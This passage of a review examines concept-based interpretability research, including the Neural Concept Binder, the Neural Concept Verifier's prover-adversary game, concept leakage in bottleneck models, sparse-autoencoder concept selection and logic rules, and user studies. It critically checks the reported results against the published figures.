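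For each puzzle, a decision tree learns from the examples which symbols go with which digit. The tree then reads the given cells, and an ordinary Sudoku program fills in the rest. In the main test, 51 cells are given and the tree must read all of them correctly. If errors were independent, a tree with 99% accuracy per cell would solve about 60% of puzzles ($0.99^{51} \approx 0.60$), and one with 95% accuracy would solve only about 7%. Fewer given cells make the task easier, unlike in a normal Sudoku. With five examples per digit, the Binder solved 21% of full CLEVR puzzles with 71 given cells and 35% of those with 31.

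This strictness comes from how the researchers connected the two programs, since the Sudoku program uses each reading without checking it. *Scaling Neuro-symbolic Problem Solving* (2025) describes a system for handwritten Sudokus whose solver can correct digits that conflict with the rules. It corrected 20% of the grids and solved 93.3% overall.

With ten examples per digit, the percentages of puzzles solved were as follows, with standard deviations over three runs:

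| Source of the concepts | CLEVR-Easy | Full CLEVR |
|---|---|---|
| True properties | 100 | 100 |
| Encoder trained with labels | 44.4 ± 2.5 | 77.7 ± 0.4 |
| Binder, no edits | 63.2 ± 27.5 | 38.2 ± 27.0 |
| Binder, edits by GPT-4 | 61.8 ± 26.1 | 27.8 ± 20.1 |
| Binder, edits by simulated human | 70.1 ± 21.5 | 49.0 ± 37.1 |
| Same, poorly encoded models excluded | 70.4 ± 26.4 | 72.7 ± 19.5 |

The introduction to *Neural Concept Binder* describes performance on downstream tasks as "on par with supervised trained models". On full CLEVR, the unedited Binder solved about half as many puzzles as the supervised encoder. On CLEVR-Easy it solved more, and its trees got 1.4% of the cells wrong, compared with 4.6% for the supervised encoder. The researchers suggest that several digits in CLEVR-Easy share a color or shape, so one mistaken property can affect many cells, and that the Binder's redundant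 concepts reduce the effect of such mistakes.

Redundant concepts are a drawback when examples are scarce. If the only example of a digit is a sphere assigned to the first purple concept, the decision tree has no information linking the second purple concept to the first. With one example per digit, the Binder solved 6.1% of CLEVR-Easy puzzles and almost none on full CLEVR, while the supervised encoder solved 35.2% and 54.9%.

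SysBinder's own discrete encodings solved no Sudoku puzzles. Their error rate was about 89% per cell, which is what guessing among nine digits would give. This is odd, because SysBinder's nearest-vector codes predicted properties well above chance with only 50 training examples. The Binder's advantage in Sudoku may therefore be weak evidence of how much information SysBinder's codes contain.

### Who made the edits

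GPT-4 described pictures of typical members of each concept. A program then deleted any concept whose members had no property in common and merged any two concepts whose members all shared a property. A single wrong description can therefore remove a good concept. GPT-4 described objects inconsistently, and on full CLEVR it caused far more deletions than the simulated human did. Its edits helped when examples were scarce, raising the share of solved CLEVR-Easy puzzles from 6.1% to 34.6% with one example per digit, but with a standard deviation of 43 points. With ten examples on full CLEVR, they lowered the share of solved puzzles by about ten points. A newer model might describe such simple objects more reliably than GPT-4, which dates from 2023.

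The "human" feedback also came from a program. The researchers trained a decision tree to predict the true property labels from the Binder's symbols, then deleted the concepts with low importance in the tree. This procedure merged no concepts and didn't involve looking at example images, although the main text describes both sources of feedback as judging such images. The best Sudoku results therefore depend on labels, which were used to edit the concepts rather than to learn them. The results don't show whether a person could make equally good edits by looking at examples.

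The last row of the table also excludes models whose encodings looked poor under the similarity inspection. On full CLEVR, the published averages and standard deviations are consistent with three edited models that solved about 92%, 53% and 2% of the puzzles. Excluding the third raises the average from 49.0% to 72.7%. The edits still helped the other two models, which gained at least 15 percentage points on average. Before the edits, those two could have averaged at most 57.4%, even if the excluded model had solved nothing.

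The same calculation for CLEVR-Easy gives about 97%, 69% and 44%. Here inspection excluded the model at 69% and kept the one at 44%. So it removed the model that failed on full CLEVR but missed the weakest one on CLEVR-Easy. With so few runs, it is hard to say how well inspection would work in general.

The wide spread also explains why the unedited Binder solved 38.2% of puzzles on full CLEVR despite misreading an average of 4.5% of cells. With independent errors, it would have solved only about 10%, but its errors were concentrated in particular models and puzzles.

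### Rules for gray cubes

The researchers also trained a Set Transformer on the Binder's symbols to classify single-object versions of the CLEVR-Hans3 classes. Using integrated gradients, they found the concepts that mattered most for each class and interpreted them by looking at examples. This is what they found for one model:

| True rule | Important concepts | Researchers' reading |
|---|---|---|
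| Large gray cube | Gray in three blocks; red or gray; large | "A large gray object" |
| Small metal cube | Cube; small in four blocks | "A small cube" |
| Large blue sphere | Sphere; blue in two blocks; small or blue; blue, green or purple | "A blue sphere" |

Each reading leaves out part of the true rule. The classifier may have learned these shorter rules, since they are enough to tell the three classes apart. For instance, only the first class contains large gray objects, so the classifier doesn't need to check that they are cubes. If it did learn the shorter rules, the explanation is accurate, and it is useful because it shows that the model would probably accept a large gray sphere in place of a cube.

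The explanation method could also have dropped the missing properties. The researchers summed the importance scores over each class, normalized them within each block and kept only concepts that scored above 0.25. If the cubes were spread evenly over five concepts in one block, each concept would score 0.2 and be dropped, even if the classifier relied heavily on shape. Showing the model a large gray sphere would help decide between these explanations.

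The table also shows that a single property can be spread across several blocks. To remove gray from this model, a person has to find it in each of them, and one of the concepts involved also covers red objects.

The test for confounders also used single objects, and gray was again the confounder for large cubes. Before correction, the classifier scored 99.2% on the confounded validation images but 79.3% on the test images, so it relied on gray, as the 2021 model had.

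The researchers tried two ways of correcting one model. The first was explanatory interactive learning, with feedback against using the gray concepts. In the second, they set those concepts to zero in the encoding and retrained the classifier. Both methods raised test accuracy, but the second raised it more. The second method also avoids balancing accuracy against an explanation penalty during training.

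However, as with the 2021 rule "never use gray", the classifier can still recognize gray by the absence of any other color. In training, this absence would be as good a shortcut as the gray symbol itself. The improvement suggests that the classifier did not rely on this absence much, perhaps because the network learns more easily from active inputs than from missing ones. Giving gray the same symbol as another color would remove the clue from that block, but the classifier could then no longer use the block to tell those two colors apart.

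## Later work on photographs and language models, and objections to concept-based explanations

Since 2025 the group has mostly taken its concepts from large pretrained models, which already cover photographs and text. This saves a lot of labeling, but the concepts are only as good as models the group did not train.

### Objects in photographs

*Object-Centric Concept-Bottlenecks* (2025), by Steinmann, Stammer, Wüst and Kersting, presents a system that describes photographs object by object, as the 2021 system did for rendered scenes. A pretrained detector proposes boxes around objects, and the system discards those that are too small, too large, uncertain or nearly the same as a better one. It then describes the whole photograph and each remaining box with SpLiCE, which expresses an image's encoding as a combination of a few words. The encoding comes from CLIP, a model that matches images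 with captions. A linear classifier, the only part that needs training, computes the answer from the scores of these words.

The classifier needs a fixed number of inputs, however many objects there are. One option is to add up the scores for each word:

$$\text{sum}(c)^l = \sum_j c_j^l$$

Here $c_j^l$ is the score of word $l$ in box $j$, and the whole photograph counts as one more box. For a photograph of a red car and a blue bicycle, the sum contains "red", "blue", "car" and "bicycle", but a blue car and a red bicycle would give much the same sum. A person can no longer tell which object was red, although the 2021 table kept this information. Taking the maximum or counting has the same drawback. Listing each object's scores separately avoids it, but this usually gave lower accuracy than the sum or the maximum, probably because the much longer input made the classifier harder to train.

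To test the system, the group made COCOLogic from COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with labeled objects. Its ten classes, such as "Pair of Pets", follow logical rules that combine objects using "and", "or", "not" and counts. The table gives accuracy in percent on COCOLogic and on SUN397, a dataset of scenes.

| Model | COCOLogic | SUN397 |
|---|---|---|
| Whole photograph | 58.8 | 74.8 |
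| Whole photograph, equal capacity | 60.0 | 74.9 |
| With objects from SAM | 62.4 | 75.1 |
| With objects from Mask R-CNN | 68.8 | 75.3 |

The equal-capacity model can use as many words as the model with objects, so extra words alone don't explain the gain. But the 68.8% result depends on Mask R-CNN, a detector trained on the same kinds of objects that appear in the COCOLogic rules. With SAM, a general-purpose model, the gain over the equal-capacity model was only 2.4 points.

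The linear classifier was also part of the problem, because it adds up evidence and so can't represent a rule such as "a dog or a cat, but not both". In *Neural Concept Verifier*, a nonlinear classifier that used SpLiCE words for the whole photograph, rather than for individual objects, scored 70.1% on COCOLogic.

These accuracies do not show that the words describe the photographs correctly. The researchers acknowledge that small boxes sometimes produce noisy concepts. They also cite Debole and colleagues, who found in *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) that concepts supervised by vision-language models can agree poorly with expert annotations even when the final answers are good. Comparing the words for each box with COCO's object labels would test this more directly.

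*Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs* (Wüst, Stammer and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to list what each image contains, then searches for a short logical program that separates positive from negative examples. When Wüst and colleagues noticed programs relying on irrelevant colors in CLEVR-Hans3, they removed "red" and "gold" from the available properties, which raised one model's accuracy by 13.3 points.

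### A helpful selector and an adversary

A nonlinear classifier can handle more complicated rules than a linear one, but it is harder to inspect. The Neural Concept Verifier makes inspection easier by giving the classifier only a few concepts per image. For CLEVR-Hans, these concepts come from the Neural Concept Binder, and for photographs they come from CLIP's similarity scores.

Three networks then train against each other. "Merlin" selects concepts that should help the classifier, "Morgana" selects concepts that should mislead it, and the classifier, "Arthur", predicts a class from the selection or abstains. Each selection has 12 concepts on CLEVR-Hans and 32 on photographs. After training, only Merlin and Arthur remain in use.

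The adversary, Morgana, is there to prevent private codes. Without her, Merlin could work out that an image shows a dog and signal this by selecting "window". Arthur would learn the code, and "window" would appear as the explanation. Morgana makes such a code risky, because she can select "window" for an image of a cat to mislead Arthur.

Two measures describe the outcome:

$$\text{completeness} = P[A(S) = y], \qquad \text{soundness} = P[A(\hat S) \in \{y, \bot\}]$$

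$S$ is Merlin's selection, $\hat S$ is Morgana's, $A$ is Arthur, $y$ is the correct class and $\bot$ means abstaining. Completeness is the usual accuracy, and soundness is how often Arthur avoids a wrong answer when Morgana selects the concepts. Soundness means little on its own, because a classifier that always abstains has perfect soundness. An earlier version of the game that selected pixels had 96.3% soundness on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs, but only 15.3% completeness.

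The Neural Concept Verifier's soundness was at least 97.9% on every dataset. Its completeness compares with the accuracy of other models as follows, in percent and without confounders in CLEVR-Hans:

| Model | COCOLogic | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet | CLEVR-Hans3 | CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear bottleneck | 58.8 | 75.4 | 68.6 | 95.4 | 89.1 |
| Nonlinear bottleneck | 70.1 | 79.3 | 69.0 | 98.1 | 97.8 |
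| Neural Concept Verifier | 75.4 | 83.3 | 67.0 | 98.9 | 97.9 |
| Standard image network | 65.8 | 81.5 | 76.0 | 97.9 | 98.7 |

Some of the Neural Concept Verifier's gains on COCOLogic and CIFAR-100 may come from its input rather than from the game. On photographs, it started from CLIP's similarity scores for the entire vocabulary, while the two bottlenecks used SpLiCE's short list of words.

The researchers also trained on the confounded versions of CLEVR-Hans, with different shares of images that lacked the confounder. These are the accuracies on test images without it:

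| Training images without the confounder | Nonlinear bottleneck, CLEVR-Hans3 | Verifier, CLEVR-Hans3 | Nonlinear bottleneck, CLEVR-Hans7 | Verifier, CLEVR-Hans7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 95.0 | 94.2 | 90.7 | 92.2 |
| 1% | 94.8 | 97.1 | 92.7 | 94.7 |
| 5% | 96.1 | 98.9 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| 20% | 98.1 | 98.8 | 97.0 | 97.7 |

According to the paper's text, the Neural Concept Verifier had the highest test accuracy in every setting, but the nonlinear bottleneck was slightly ahead on CLEVR-Hans3 with no clean images. The method helped most with a few clean images, about 105 in the 1% setting. That makes sense, because Morgana can only exploit mistakes that show up in the training data. Even the linear bottleneck scored 90.5% on CLEVR-Hans3 with no clean images and no feedback, close to the 91.3% that the 2021 system reached after feedback. The choice of encoder and classifier evidently matters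 a great deal on this benchmark.

### What the guarantee requires

The method builds on a theorem about how informative Merlin's selections are. Take the concept values that Merlin selects from one image. Their precision is the probability that another image with the same values belongs to the same class. For one class against the rest, the average precision is at least

$$1 - \varepsilon_c - \frac{r\,\varepsilon_s}{1 - \varepsilon_c + r\,\varepsilon_s / B}, \qquad r = \frac{\kappa}{\alpha}$$

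The error $\varepsilon_c$ is how often Arthur fails with Merlin's selection, $\varepsilon_s$ is how often Morgana fools Arthur, and $B$ measures how unequal the classes are in size. Researchers can estimate all three from data, but they generally can't estimate $\kappa$ or $\alpha$.

The first of these, $\kappa$, covers a case in which uninformative features pass both tests. A set of features can occur equally often in both classes but be spread over many images of one class and concentrated in a few images of the other. Merlin can then use the features on many images, while Morgana can use them to fool Arthur on only a few. The second, $\alpha$, compares Morgana's success at finding convincing features with Merlin's. Arthur may look sound only because a weak Morgana has not found the features that would fool it.

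These quantities can make the guarantee useless. With equal classes and both errors at 1%, the bound is 98% if $r = 1$ but 49% if $r = 100$, which is no better than guessing. The theory limits $\kappa$ to the number of possible selections from one input. This limit may be useful for image patches of a fixed size, but it can be huge for concepts, since there are about $10^{26}$ ways to select 32 concepts from just 100. The researchers treat the theory as motivation for the method and do not claim to have measured the bound.

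Even a strong bound would apply only to the given data distribution. If large gray cubes occur in only one class, "gray" is informative and can contribute to high precision.

### Leakage and concepts with the wrong meaning

The game also does not depend on what the concepts are called. Swapping the displayed names "cube" and "sphere" would make the explanations wrong without changing completeness or soundness.

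A related problem is leakage, in which a concept encoding carries information that the named concepts do not express. For example, the exact scores for "fur", "grass" and "window" might together identify a breed of dog. Leakage also undermines corrections, because changing "gray" to "red" has little effect if the other scores still encode the original color.

Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models*, with Stammer as a co-author, show how severe leakage can be. Many recent bottlenecks compute the concept scores from an image encoding $z$ with one matrix, $W_c$, and the answer from those scores with another, $W_f$. The two steps collapse into one:

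$$\hat y = W_f (W_c z) = W z$$

If there are at least as many independent concept scores as numbers in $z$, $W_f$ can undo $W_c$ and reproduce any linear classifier on the original encoding, so the concepts impose no restriction. Linear bottlenecks therefore scored above 85% on ImageNet100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, even when the "concepts" were random strings of letters or terms from Roman law.

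Tapli and colleagues added a nonlinear step to the concept encoder. With this step, replacing the relevant concepts with random strings lowered accuracy by about 25 points, from 85.5% to roughly 60%. The change therefore makes the choice of concepts matter, but it doesn't remove the leakage, since guessing would give 1%.

They also propose checking a concept set before training by measuring how concentrated each image's scores are on a few concepts. They use the entropy of the 100 highest concept scores, which reaches its maximum of $\ln 100 \approx 4.61$ when all the scores are equal. On ImageNet100, the entropy was 3.66 for relevant concepts and 4.57 for random strings. On birds, the difference was much smaller (4.31 against 4.55), even though people had chosen the bird attributes for the purpose.

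These experiments did not include the two Darmstadt systems for photographs. The matrix argument does not transfer directly to either system, because SpLiCE solves a separate optimization problem for each image and the Neural Concept Verifier passes only 32 scores to a nonlinear classifier. Still, 32 exact scores can hold a lot of information, as can the choice of which 32 to pass on. Repeating both experiments with random vocabularies would give some idea of how much information leaks.

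A model can also have wrong concepts without any leakage. Suppose a network learns colors only from being told whether two objects match. It could record red objects as "blue" and blue objects as "red" and still answer every question correctly. The mistake would become obvious only in a new task, such as finding the red objects. Bortolotti and colleagues discuss these reasoning shortcuts, in which a model reaches right answers using concepts with the wrong meaning, in *Shortcuts and Identifiability in Concept-Based Models from a Neuro-Symbolic Lens* (2025). The two systems for photographs avoid learning wrong concepts this way because they freeze the concept extractor before training on the answers. But the extractor may already have had the wrong meanings before it was frozen, which is the problem Debole and colleagues found.

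### Keeping fewer concepts

To check what the concepts mean, a person needs a list short enough to read. *ANYBOTTLE* (Stammer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) starts with a large pool of unnamed concepts from a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses another network's internal activity as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary.

An ordinary classifier that nobody can easily inspect serves as the teacher. In each round, AnyBottle fits the teacher's outputs using the concepts selected so far and computes the remaining error $R$. It looks for candidates in image regions that the teacher relies on and the current concepts miss, then adds the one with the highest score:

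$$s_j = \frac{\lVert c_j^\top R \rVert}{\lVert c_j \rVert}$$

Here $c_j$ lists how active candidate $j$ is on each image, so a high score means the candidate follows the pattern the current set can't explain. Naming comes last, when there are few enough concepts to test carefully.

On average across six image datasets, AnyBottle selected 145 concepts and came within 0.4 points of the teacher's accuracy. Random selection used 231 concepts and lost 2.1 points. Single predictions can use far fewer concepts. A photograph of a gorilla needed two for 90% confidence, while a polar bear needed 14 for 95%. The method did worst on skin lesions, where it needed 135 concepts to reach 90% of the bottleneck's own full accuracy.

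AnyBottle copies the teacher's shortcuts along with the rest of its behavior. If the teacher relies on gray, AnyBottle is likely to select gray. Stammer and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that people can find a shortcut more easily in a short list, but they leave checking the automatic names to future work. They also expect only limited leakage, since each concept is a single number. However, concepts that are only on or off usually required a larger set for the same accuracy, so the exact strengths probably carry some information that the names don't convey.

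### Logical rules inside a language model

Helff, Härle and colleagues (2025), in *ActivationReasoning*, use sparse autoencoder features from language models as terms in logical rules. To represent "bridge", they compare each feature's average activity on words labeled as bridges with its activity on other words, and keep the features with the largest difference. A threshold then decides whether the concept is present in a text. One of their rules is

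$$\text{Bridge} \land \text{San Francisco} \land \text{USA} \rightarrow \text{Golden Gate Bridge}$$

When the first three concepts are present, the system adds the fourth, even if the autoencoder has no feature for it. It keeps applying rules until nothing new follows. It can then push the language model toward a conclusion by adding the corresponding features to the model's internal activity. Because the rule is explicit, a reader can see that it would also apply to a text about San Francisco's Bay Bridge.

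The researchers tested the system on logic puzzles that require up to five steps (PrOntoQA), on more naturally worded ones (ProverQA) and on matching the colors of train cars to national flags (Rail2Country). The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model | PrOntoQA, five steps | ProverQA, hard | Rail2Country, colors named | Rail2Country, colors described |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.3 | 36.8 | 41.0 | 29.7 |
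| Same, with rules | 95.3 | 70.8 | 74.7 | 62.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 47.9 | 25.8 | 35.3 | 25.7 |
| Same, with rules | 93.5 | 69.6 | 93.7 | 86.0 |
| GPT-4o | 66.4 | 46.4 | 82.7 | 69.0 |

The comparison with GPT-4o, a 2024 model, is uneven because Helff and colleagues encoded each puzzle's rules for a separate logic program, whereas GPT-4o had to read and apply the rules itself. The logic program also explains why five steps were no harder than one. The results show that the features can identify the relevant facts well enough for the program to use, but they don't show that the language model reasons better.

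Helff and colleagues learned the color concepts from texts that named the colors, then tested them on phrases such as "colored like a tomato" (last column). Accuracy with Gemma fell by only about eight points, so these features respond to more than color words such as "red".

In a test on unsafe text, balanced accuracy rose from 57.9% with single autoencoder features to 83.0% with small decision trees that combine several features. The improvement came from better detectors. Logic contributed little, because the rules only mapped categories such as "terrorism" to "unsafe". Even the best detectors achieved only 62.0% on misinformation.

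Feature labels are also easiest to doubt when they name abstract concepts. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, selected features that were much more active on texts with step-by-step reasoning than on other texts. They then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into texts without reasoning. Depending on the model, layer and dataset, this activated 45% to 90% of the features, including those where the effect was small.

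They had another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, write counterexamples for 248 of the remaining features. It tried to activate each feature with text that contained no reasoning, and to reword reasoning so that the feature did not activate. None of the 248 qualified as a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to stock phrases such as "Let's break down".

ActivationReasoning selects features by a similar contrast, so the same thing could happen to its concepts. The risk is smaller for "bridge", because a feature that responds to the word is often right, and greater for "hate speech", because a textbook may use the same words as an abuser. Ma and colleagues tested single features and do not rule out that combinations work better, as combinations did in the safety test. Their criteria are also strict, and some features for simple concepts might fail them too.

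### Whether concepts help people decide

Even accurate concepts may not help the person reading them. The email and sparrow studies by Bogani and colleagues, which the group had no part in, also compared people's accuracy with and without concepts. Each person classified ten items. The researchers assigned participants at random to four kinds of support and chose the items so that the model was right on eight of the ten. Participants' accuracy in percent was:

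| Support | Emails | Sparrows |
|---|---|---|
| None | 76 | 73 |
| Model's answer | 81 | 79 |
| Answer and concepts | 83 | 82 |
| Answer and concepts that people could change | 83 | 83 |

Participants who saw the concepts were right two to four percentage points more often than those who saw only the answer, but none of these differences was statistically significant. Participants with concepts did only slightly better than the model alone, which was right 80% of the time by design. The benefit was clearest when the model misclassified an email. In those cases, participants who could see but not change the concepts were right 68% of the time, compared with 55% for those who saw only the answer.

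Being able to change the concepts made a significant difference only for sparrows, and only after the researchers excluded the 30 of 86 people who never changed any. The rest scored 86%, compared with 79% for people who saw only the answer (p = 0.049). This is weak evidence, because the exclusion probably removed less motivated people from only one group. Bogani and colleagues acknowledge this problem but doubt that it explains the whole effect, since the same exclusion made no difference for emails.

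People who changed concepts also rated the model slightly lower on whether it could outperform a novice. That could be a drawback, or a reasonable response to a model that was wrong on one item in five.

The conditions favored concept-based explanations. There were only six concepts, and for the sparrows the researchers chose photographs in which all six were visible and checked the labels by hand. The Neural Concept Verifier shows 32 concepts for each photograph, and nobody has checked those by hand.
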